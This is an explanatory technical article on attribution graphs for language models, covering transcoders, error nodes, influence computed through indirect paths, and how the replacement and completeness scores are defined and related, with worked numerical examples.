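# Replacement and completeness scores for attribution graphs

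## What is an attribution graph, and why is part of it left unexplained?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one output for one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, internal quantities that a person can try to interpret, and the output. Each edge carries a number that measures one node's direct contribution to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the method. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the mechanisms inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

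For example, Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for that output, three main paths start at the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path runs through internal units that promote its word's first letter in the correct position, and the paths then meet at units that promote "DAG" as a whole.

Attribution graphs are incomplete because their interpretable units only approximate the model's internal values. The method puts the difference in separate error nodes, which nobody can interpret. If most of an output traces back to error nodes, the graph explains little of that output, even if its interpretable parts look convincing.

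### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes a set of weights, its attention pattern, that fixes how much a position draws from itself and from each earlier one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a conference paper from 2024, layer $l$ updates the stream at position $t$ like this:

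$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

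Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers wrote, and we can ask what each term contributed. The MLPs complicate this because their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so contributions do not pass through them in fixed proportions. A single neuron also tends to fire for many unrelated reasons. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for computing these graphs, gives the usual explanation that models probably have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons.

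### Features and transcoders

Researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, so that they don't have to interpret the model's neurons directly. It converts a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given token, and then uses the nonzero numbers to reconstruct a target vector. Each entry in the list is called a feature. A person labels what a feature stands for by looking at the passages on which it activates most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. A label might be "the word *digital*" or "plural noun at the end of a subject", and it can be wrong or too coarse.

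The best-known sparse dictionaries, sparse autoencoders, rebuild the same vector that they took in. They describe a state of the model without saying how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input, and can therefore stand in for the MLP. Others had proposed the idea; Dunefsky and colleagues worked it out and built the first method for tracing circuits through it. Their per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes the MLP input $x$ and computes

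$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly each feature activates, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the vector that each feature writes. Training penalises error in the predicted output, and it also penalises total activation, which keeps most features inactive. In a blind test on 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, the authors also found a pattern in 41, compared with 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. A "feature" is therefore a unit that researchers hope to interpret but may not be able to.

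These dictionaries are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study of planning in the open Qwen-3 models, used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced PLTs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features still read the residual stream at one layer, but each can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the reconstruction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$:

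$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU works like ReLU with a threshold above zero. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the reconstruction at layer 5 is the sum of what features at layers 1 to 5 write there. This is meant to shorten paths in the graph. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) represent each repetition as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. However, for a model with L layers, a CLT needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs do.

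Neither kind of transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs exactly. Anthropic's largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%.

Reconstruction error varies widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the MLP output. When every layer had ten active features per token, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. With their own method, which lets layers share a total number of active features,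 each doubling of the dictionary lowered overall FVU by about 11% of its value, and each doubling of the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. Halving the error would take a dictionary some 75 times larger if the dictionary trend held far beyond the sizes they tried, so these graphs will include error for a while.

### The replacement model and its local version

After training a transcoder, one can replace the MLPs entirely with its reconstructions of their outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It runs on its own from prompt to output and recomputes the attention patterns. Its computation drifts from the original model's because errors compound across layers. A small error at layer 1 changes the input to layer 2, so the features there receive vectors slightly unlike any that the original model produces, and the transcoder was trained only on vectors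 from the original.

For the study of a single prompt, the authors therefore build a second object, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things: its attention patterns, the denominators by which its normalization steps rescale the residual stream, and the true output of every MLP. They hold the patterns and denominators fixed at those values. Then, at each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction:

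$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$$

Every MLP output is now exact, so all later activations and the logits are exact too. The match holds only for this prompt, because the error terms are constants measured on it. Changing even one word requires computing them again. The paper compares the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it farther away.

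Attribution graphs describe the local replacement model.

### Why the edges are linear

A transformer has nonlinear steps in three places: the MLPs, the computation of attention patterns, and normalization. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and freezing turns the attention patterns and normalization denominators into constants. The path from one feature's output to another's input then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so doubling an earlier feature's activation doubles its contribution to a later one, regardless of the other features' activations. However, because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one position and not another.

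The edge weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},\,t}$$

In the formula, feature $s$ writes a decoder vector at each layer $\ell$ between its own layer $\ell_s$ and the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ carries that vector forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, possibly to another token position. The encoder vector of $t$ then picks out the part that $t$ responds to. When source and target are at the same position and no attention head lies on the route, $J$ drops out (apart from the fixed rescaling), and the virtual weight is the product of the decoder vectors and the encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues had derived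 this simpler form for PLTs. They stressed that it separates the activation, which depends on the prompt, from a part that depends only on the trained weights.

For example, if a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes the letter D, the edge weight is 2. A source with activation 1 and virtual weight −3 has an edge weight of −3, which lowers the target's value. The weights of all edges into a feature add up exactly to its preactivation, the value before the threshold applies. Hanna and colleagues note that one backward pass through the frozen model gives the exact direct effect of all earlier nodes on a given target, while older methods either required one run of the model per feature or gave only estimates.

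### Four kinds of node

Zhuo and colleagues list the nodes of an attribution graph as follows.

| Node | Number in the graph | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One per prompt token | No | Yes |
| Feature | One per active feature at each token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | One per layer and token position | No | Yes |
| Logit | One per output token under study | Yes | No |

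The choice of logits in the last row varies. Zhuo and colleagues trace only the logit of the most probable next token. By default, the circuit-tracer library uses the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

On a 20-token prompt, the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model would yield around 1,760 feature nodes and 340 error nodes, 20 for each of the 17 layers that have an MLP. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune a graph before trying to read it.

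In the table, only prompt tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced backwards from the logit must end at one of them. An explanation should end at a prompt token, so a path that ends at an error node leaves the explanation incomplete.

### What an error node contains

An error node holds one vector, the part of one MLP's output at one position that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The vector may mix many things together, and it comes with no list of example passages. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the original model, the MLP computed the missing part from its input, just as it computed the rest, and that input depended on the prompt. But the local replacement model has no rule for generating the missing part and inserts the measured value as a constant, so its causes can't be traced in the graph.

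How much of a problem this is depends on the prompt. The same authors studied a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the authors could not trace where the refusal came from. They do not find this surprising, because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

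Error nodes were in use before attribution graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) included them in circuits built from sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in the relevant vectors, but removing the error nodes for the residual stream made the model's performance collapse, so a small share of variance can evidently matter a lot to the computation. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Error nodes also accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better autoencoders, and the paper suggested that this could be used to measure autoencoder quality. Dunefsky and colleagues did not include error nodes in their circuits, which Ameisen and colleagues list as one difference from their own method.

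The errors presumably include features that a larger dictionary would have learned, and Ameisen and colleagues give dictionary size as one cause. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the original activation could predict the error, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The function predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size, so the errors are far from random noise.

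The part that no linear function predicted was harder to reconstruct with new autoencoders than the predictable part, and the features they produced were less interpretable. This suggests that it contains fewer features still to be learned. In the middle layers, it stayed at roughly the same level as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. Larger dictionaries also had high errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. These results are for autoencoders, and a transcoder's errors may divide up differently because it has to imitate a computation rather than copy a vector. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that scale alone will reduce the error nodes to zero.

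### Why an exact match proves nothing

The exact agreement between the local replacement model and the original is no evidence that the features are good. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. For example, a transcoder whose decoder weights are all zero reconstructs every MLP output as zero. The error term at each layer and position then equals the entire MLP output, and adding it back restores the original model perfectly. A dictionary of random features would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would cancel its reconstruction errors.

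One way to test the features is to run the replacement model without the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this on text from an open dataset and checked whether the most probable next token stayed the same. To exclude trivial cases, they kept only those in which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original on 50% of these prompts. Larger dictionaries did better than smaller ones, and CLTs did better than PLTs. The 50% figure is not an estimate for ordinary text, because the filter removes both easy tokens and tokens that the original model got wrong.

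The authors call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere can ruin the result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for such tests because a replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to interventions as the original does. The test has a drawback for someone reading a particular graph, since it evaluates a model without error terms and the graph describes a model with them. A failed match does not show which part of the graph is unreliable, and even when features carry nine tenths of the computation in a graph, the model without error terms may still predict a different token from the original.

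The softer alternative is to leave the errors in and measure how much depends on them, as the replacement and completeness scores do. Counting error nodes would not measure this, because hundreds of them may have almost no effect. Adding up the direct edges from error nodes to the logit would miss indirect effects, because an error at layer 2 can affect the output entirely through later features, each of which looks well explained on its own.

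## How is influence through indirect paths turned into shares of the output?

A measure of how much the output depends on errors must include every path in the graph to capture indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues convert each edge weight into a share of its target's inputs, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the products for all paths from one node to another. The sum is the first node's influence on the second.

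### From edge weights to input shares

The calculation starts from the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, which has one row and one column for every node. The entry $A_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from source $u$ to target $v$, so row $v$ holds the weights of the edges into $v$, and column $u$ holds the weights of the edges out of $u$. Many textbooks use the opposite order, with the source first.

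The matrix for the 20-token prompt on Anthropic's 18-layer model, with one logit, is about 2,120 by 2,120, or about 4.5 million entries. The 360 rows for embeddings and error nodes contain only zeros.

The edges in a logit's row depend on what the logit is measured against. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a node that did only this would have large edges to the raw logits but no effect on the model's prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the circuit-tracer library avoids this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. An edge into the logit for "DAG" then measures how much a node raises that logit relative to the average.

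The next step removes the signs and divides each row by its sum. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

The entries of $\hat{A}$ are the input shares, which add up to 1 in the row of every feature and logit. Because of the absolute values, a contribution of −3 counts as much as one of +3. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. To avoid division by zero in rows of zeros, their pseudocode uses a divisor of at least $10^{-8}$, which leaves those rows at zero.

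A graph with one prompt token, two features, one logit and three error nodes ($e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$) is small enough to work through by hand. Each error node here feeds a single target, although a real error node has edges to many later nodes.

| Target | Edge weights into it | Input shares |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $f_1$ | token +3, $e_1$ −1 | token 0.75, $e_1$ 0.25 |
| Feature $f_2$ | $f_1$ +2, token +1, $e_2$ +1 | $f_1$ 0.5, token 0.25, $e_2$ 0.25 |
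| Logit | $f_2$ +3, $f_1$ +1, $e_3$ +1 | $f_2$ 0.6, $f_1$ 0.2, $e_3$ 0.2 |

The signed edge weights add up to a value of 2 for $f_1$, 4 for $f_2$ and 5 for the logit.

### Multiplying along paths and adding them up

The strength of a path is the product of the input shares along it, because each step takes a fraction of the previous fraction. In the example, $f_2$ provides 0.6 of the logit's inputs, $f_1$ provides 0.5 of the inputs to $f_2$, and the token provides 0.75 of the inputs to $f_1$. The path from the token through both features therefore has strength 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.225. The token also reaches the logit through $f_1$ alone, with strength 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and through $f_2$ alone, with strength 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Its influence on the logit is the sum of the three path strengths, 0.525.

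Matrix multiplication does this for all pairs of nodes at once. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for a target $v$ and a source $u$ is

$$(\hat{A}^2)_{v,u} = \sum_m \hat{A}_{v,m}\,\hat{A}_{m,u}$$

which adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths from $u$ to $v$, one for each intermediate node $m$. In the same way, $\hat{A}^3$ covers paths of three edges, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ adds the powers together:

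$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the example, the logit's row in each power looks like this:

| Matrix | Token | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{A}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $\hat{A}^2$ | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
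| $\hat{A}^3$ | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\hat{A}^4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Feature $f_1$ has a direct share of only 0.2 in the logit but an influence of 0.5, because it also acts through $f_2$. The three error nodes together have an influence of 0.475. Counting only direct edges would leave out $e_1$ and $e_2$ and put the errors at 0.2.

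The separate powers also show how long the paths are. In the example, the two-edge token paths have a total strength of 0.3 and the three-edge path has a strength of 0.225, so the strength-weighted average length is about 2.4 edges. Ameisen and colleagues use this average to measure how hard a graph is to follow. For one analogy about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features.

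### Why the series ends

The infinite sum of powers of $\hat{A}$ has only finitely many nonzero terms because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one. A path from a prompt token to a logit can therefore visit at most one feature per layer. In a model with $L$ MLP layers, the longest path has $L + 1$ edges, so every higher power of $\hat{A}$ is zero. Anthropic's research model has 17 MLP layers, so its longest path has 18 edges.

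The formula with the inverse follows from this. If $\hat{A}^{K+1} = 0$, then

$$(I - \hat{A})(I + \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \cdots + \hat{A}^K) = I - \hat{A}^{K+1} = I$$

The second factor is the inverse of $I - \hat{A}$. Subtracting $I$ from this inverse removes the paths of length zero, which lead from each node to itself.

The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* makes the same point using the matrix's shape. With the nodes in layer order, all nonzero entries of $\hat{A}$ lie below the diagonal, and some power of such a matrix is always zero. The inverse is therefore exact, and convergence is not a concern. The post reports a test on an artificial transcoder with eight layers and 306 active nodes, where the eighth power was exactly zero.

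The full inverse is unnecessary if only the influence on the logit matters. One can give the logit a weight of 1 and work backwards through the layers. To get a node's weight, one multiplies the weight of each node it feeds by its own share in that node, then adds the products. In the example, $f_2$ gets 0.6, $f_1$ gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the token gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.525.

### A random walk backwards from the logit

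The same numbers describe a random walk. The walk starts at the logit and moves to one of its inputs, each chosen with probability equal to that input's share. It repeats this step from each node it reaches, until it reaches a node without inputs.

In the example, the walk moves from the logit to $f_2$ with probability 0.6, to $f_1$ with probability 0.2 and to $e_3$ with probability 0.2. The probability that it takes a particular path is the product of the shares along that path, which is the path's strength. A node's influence on the logit is therefore the probability that the walk reaches it. The walk ends at the token 52.5% of the time and at an error node 47.5% of the time.

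These two figures have to add up to 100%. The shares at every feature and logit add up to 1, so the walk can always continue from there. It can't go round in circles, so it must end after a limited number of steps, and only embeddings and error nodes have no inputs. Zhuo and colleagues derive the same result, which a single sum can express:

$$\sum_{u \,\in\, E \cup R} B_{t,u} = 1$$

where $t$ is the logit, $E$ is the set of embeddings and $R$ is the set of error nodes. This is why influence can be read as a share of the output. All of the logit's influence traces back to either the prompt or the errors.

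The influences of features do not add up in this way. In the example, the influences of $f_1$ and $f_2$ sum to 1.1, because a walk that passes through both is counted twice. The probability of passing through both is 0.3, so the probability of passing through at least one is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. Finding the share that runs through a group of features requires counting each path once rather than adding up the features' influences.

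Researchers also use influence to choose which parts of a graph to compute. Computing each feature's row takes a backward pass through the model, and long prompts have too many active features to compute every row. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start with the logits' rows, estimate influence from the rows computed so far, compute the rows of the most influential features, and repeat. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the same approach and stopped at 7,500 features.

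For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues treat a feature as an error if they have not computed its row, so the backward walk also stops at these features. Suppose they had computed the rows of the logit and $f_2$ in the example, but not the row of $f_1$. The walk would then end at the token with probability 0.15, at $e_2$ or $e_3$ with probability 0.35, and at $f_1$ with probability 0.5. These probabilities still sum to 1, but the token's share is much smaller than the 0.525 it has in the full graph.

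### Combining several logits

A graph often has more than one logit, because the model gives several next tokens a real chance. Each logit has its own row in $B$. Ameisen and colleagues average these rows, weighting each by the probability of its token. For logits $k$ with probabilities $p_k$, the influence of node $u$ is

$$s_u = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, B_{k,u}}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.72 and another 0.24, and a prompt token has an influence of 0.525 on the first logit and 0.725 on the second. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined influence is 0.575. The only change to the random walk is that its starting logit is drawn with these weights. The influences of the embeddings and errors still add up to 1.

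Circuit-tracer's default of ten tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability, comes from Ameisen and colleagues. They chose the 95% threshold arbitrarily and report that fewer than three tokens were enough to reach it in the cases they studied. When the model is very unsure, the ten tokens may cover much less than 95%, so the average describes only part of the prediction. Zhuo and colleagues use a single logit, so their figures measure influence on that logit rather than an average over several.

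The choice of target matters because a node can have a large influence without favouring one answer over another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The authors measured what proportion of the influence between the prompt and the logits ran through features for the planned word. When the correct article was "an", the proportion tended to be higher if the model got it right, but it was never large. They think much of the influence runs through features that promote articles in general, raising both "a" and "an".

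Averaging over the two logits doesn't remove features that influence both. The library by Hanna and colleagues can trace the difference between two logits instead. A feature that raises both equally has no direct edge to that difference. The shares then measure influence on the model's preference for one token over the other, which is often more interesting.

### An indexing error in the published pseudocode

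The pseudocode in Ameisen and colleagues' appendix doesn't match their description. Its comments define the matrix in the order (target, source), as in the text. It then computes each node's influence on the logits as

$$B\,w$$

where $w$ is a column of weights that holds each logit's probability and is zero for all other nodes. With this indexing, the product gives the influence of the logits on each node. Logits feed nothing, so their columns in $B$ are empty and the result is zero for every node. The correct product is

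$$w^{T} B$$

which adds up the logits' rows, weighted by probability, as the text describes. In the worked example, $w^{T}B$ gives the bottom row of the table of powers, and $Bw$ gives only zeros.

The same mistake occurs in the part of the pseudocode that scores edges. An edge's score is the probability that the backward walk uses it, calculated as the edge's input share times its target's influence. The pseudocode sets each logit's score to its probability because $B$ leaves out paths of length zero and so gives logits no influence on themselves. If every other node had a score of zero, only edges that lead directly into a logit would have a positive score. The graphs that Anthropic published contain many longer paths, so the mistake is presumably in the write-up and not in the code that produced them. An implementation based on the appendix needs to transpose $B$ or put the weights on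 the left.

The pseudocode also leaves out the division by total probability. If the chosen tokens cover 96% of the probability, the influences of embeddings and errors add up to 0.96 instead of 1. This doesn't change the ranking of nodes or the ratio between embeddings and errors.

### What normalization discards

Dividing by the row sum removes information about the overall size of a node's inputs. If the two edges into $f_1$ were 0.003 and −0.001 instead of 3 and −1, its row in $\hat{A}$ would be the same. A weakly active feature usually has small edges to later nodes, so little influence reaches it. But it passes all of that influence on to its inputs, just as a strongly active feature would.

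The shares also don't reflect how close a feature is to its threshold, which is one reason influence doesn't predict the effect of removing a node. In the example, suppose we remove $f_1$ and change nothing else except what follows from its removal. Feature $f_2$ loses 2 of its 4 units of input. If it stays active, its contribution to the logit falls from 3 to 1.5. The logit also loses the direct contribution of 1 from $f_1$, so it falls by half, from 5 to 2.5, which matches the influence of 0.5.

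Now suppose $f_2$ has a threshold of 3. Its remaining input of 2 is too low, so it switches off. The logit falls from 5 to 1, a drop of 80%. The influence of $f_1$ is still 0.5, because the calculation doesn't use the threshold.

The match in the first case also depended on every edge into $f_2$ and the logit being positive. Removing $e_1$, whose edge is negative, would raise the logit, but its influence of 0.125 doesn't show the direction of this effect. In the real model, removing a feature can also activate others that were inactive on the original prompt and have no node in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that such features could dampen the effect of the removal. Influence is still useful for identifying which nodes matter, and in their tests it tracked the effects of removal better than direct edge weights did.

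Some causes have almost no influence in the graph because they don't act through its edges. In the acronym example, the word "National" barely influences the logit for "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. The shares of the other nodes still add up to 1, so the total doesn't show that anything is missing.

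## What do the two scores measure, and how are they related?

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues introduced both scores in 2025. Zhuo and colleagues call replacement global because it depends on whole paths, and completeness local because it depends on single steps.

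Both scores range from 0 to 1, but they can differ widely on the same graph. The small graph with one token, two features and three error nodes has a replacement score of 0.525 and a completeness score of 0.774.

### Calculating the replacement score

For a single logit $t$ and the set of embeddings $E$, Zhuo and colleagues define the replacement score as

$$R = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

This is the probability that the backward random walk ends at a prompt token, which is 0.525 in the example.

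When there are several logits, the sum uses their combined influence. Code that skips dividing by the chosen tokens' total probability understates the score. For example, if those tokens cover only 80% of the probability, a score of 0.525 becomes 0.42. Dividing by the total influence of embeddings and errors corrects this.

The replacement score is the fraction of paths to the logits that start at embeddings rather than error nodes, with each path weighted by its strength. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to conversations, describes replacement as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. Taken literally, this fraction is always 100%, because error nodes have no inputs and so no path that starts at an embedding can pass through one.

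A token's embedding can reach the logit through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through any features, and the formula counts this direct edge as explained. Even a transcoder whose decoder weights are all zero can therefore have a replacement score above zero. Its score is the tokens' direct share of the logit's inputs, which is a useful baseline for judging how much the features add.

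Despite the name, a replacement score of 0.6 does not mean that the replacement model predicts the right token 60% of the time.

### Calculating the completeness score

Completeness starts with a separate figure for each node. With $F$ for the set of features, the share of node $v$'s inputs that does not come from errors is

$$f_v = \sum_{u \,\in\, E \cup F} \hat{A}_{v,u}$$

The score is the weighted average of these shares over the features and the logit:

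$$C = \frac{f_t + \sum_{v \in F} B_{t,v}\, f_v}{1 + \sum_{v \in F} B_{t,v}}$$

The logit has a weight of 1 because every backward walk starts there. Its weight has to be added separately, since $B$ leaves out paths of length zero.

| Node | Weight | Non-error share of inputs | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| $f_2$ | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.450 |
| $f_1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
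| Total | 2.1 | | 1.625 |

Dividing 1.625 by 2.1 gives 0.774. The weights keep the many features with almost no influence from dominating the average.

Completeness is higher than replacement here because it counts an input from a feature as explained even if some of that feature's own inputs are errors. Half of the inputs to $f_2$ come from $f_1$, and the formula counts all of that half as explained, although a quarter of the inputs to $f_1$ are errors. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as giving more "partial credit". The path from $e_1$ through $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the logit adds nothing to the replacement score because it starts at an error, but two of its three edges count as explained for completeness.

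### The link between the scores

Zhuo and colleagues do not state a relation between the two scores, but one follows from their formulas. Let $N$ be the average number of edges in a backward walk, including walks that end at errors. For any single graph,

$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{N}$$

The proof counts steps. A walk takes one step from the logit and one step from each feature it reaches. It can reach a feature only once, so the expected number of steps from that feature equals the feature's influence. The average length is therefore

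$$N = 1 + \sum_{v \in F} B_{t,v}$$

which is the denominator of the completeness score.

From node $v$, the walk steps to an error with probability $1 - f_v$. Adding this up over the logit and the features, with the same weights as before, gives the expected number of steps that land on an error:

$$(1 - f_t) + \sum_{v \in F} B_{t,v}\,(1 - f_v) = N(1 - C)$$

But a walk stops at the first error it reaches, so it makes at most one such step. The expected number of these steps is therefore the probability of ending at an error, which is $1 - R$. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by $N$ gives the formula.

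In the example, walks have one edge with probability 0.2, two edges with probability 0.5 and three edges with probability 0.3, so the average number of edges is $N = 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.1$. The formula gives $1 - C = 0.475 / 2.1 = 0.226$, which matches the completeness score of 0.774. The average for token paths in the same graph is higher, at 2.4 edges, because it leaves out walks that end at error nodes.

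The relation also holds with several logits, as long as both scores weight them the same way. It does not hold for averages over many prompts. Suppose one graph has $R = 0.9$ and $N = 2$, and another has $R = 0.3$ and $N = 7$. Their completeness scores are 0.95 and 0.90, so the average scores are 0.6 for replacement and 0.925 for completeness. With these averages, the formula gives a walk length of 5.3, but the true average is 4.5.

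### Why depth separates them

Every walk has at least one edge, so $N$ is at least 1 and completeness is never lower than replacement. The scores are equal only if no influence comes from errors or no feature influences the logit. When two graphs have the same replacement score below 1, the one with longer walks has the higher completeness score.

Suppose every node gets 10% of its inputs from errors, and every walk that avoids errors takes the same number of steps to reach the prompt. The replacement score is then 0.9 raised to the power of the number of steps.

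| Steps to the prompt | Completeness | Replacement | Average walk length $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 5.7 |

Completeness stays the same because each step has the same error share, while replacement falls because a longer path has more steps where error can enter. In deep graphs, a small difference in completeness can therefore accompany a large difference in replacement. If the error share in the eight-step graph fell from 10% to 5%, completeness would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and replacement from 0.43 to 0.66.

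The table is only an illustration, because real graphs have uneven error shares and paths of many lengths. Still, the same pattern appears in two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for one prompt, one using a CLT and the other using PLTs. Their completeness scores were nearly equal (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs), but their replacement scores were very different (0.61 and 0.37). The formula implies average walks of about 2.0 edges for the CLT and 2.9 for the PLTs.

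Completeness can be high even when replacement is zero. Suppose a chain of nine features leads to the logit, and each feature gets all its input from the one before it, except the first, which gets all its input from an error node. No influence comes from the prompt, so $R = 0$. Nine of the ten edges start at features, so $C = 0.9$. Someone reading this graph could trace the computation back through all nine features without learning what in the prompt caused it.

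Completeness also depends on where an error enters the graph. Suppose a chain of three features connects the prompt to the logit, and either the logit or one of the features gets 40% of its input from an error. The replacement score is 0.6 wherever the error enters. If it enters at the logit, 40% of walks end after one step, so $N$ is 2.8 and completeness is 0.86. If it enters at the feature next to the prompt, every walk has four edges, so $N$ is 4 and completeness is 0.90. Completeness is higher in the second case because the walks that end at the error first pass through three nodes with no error input.

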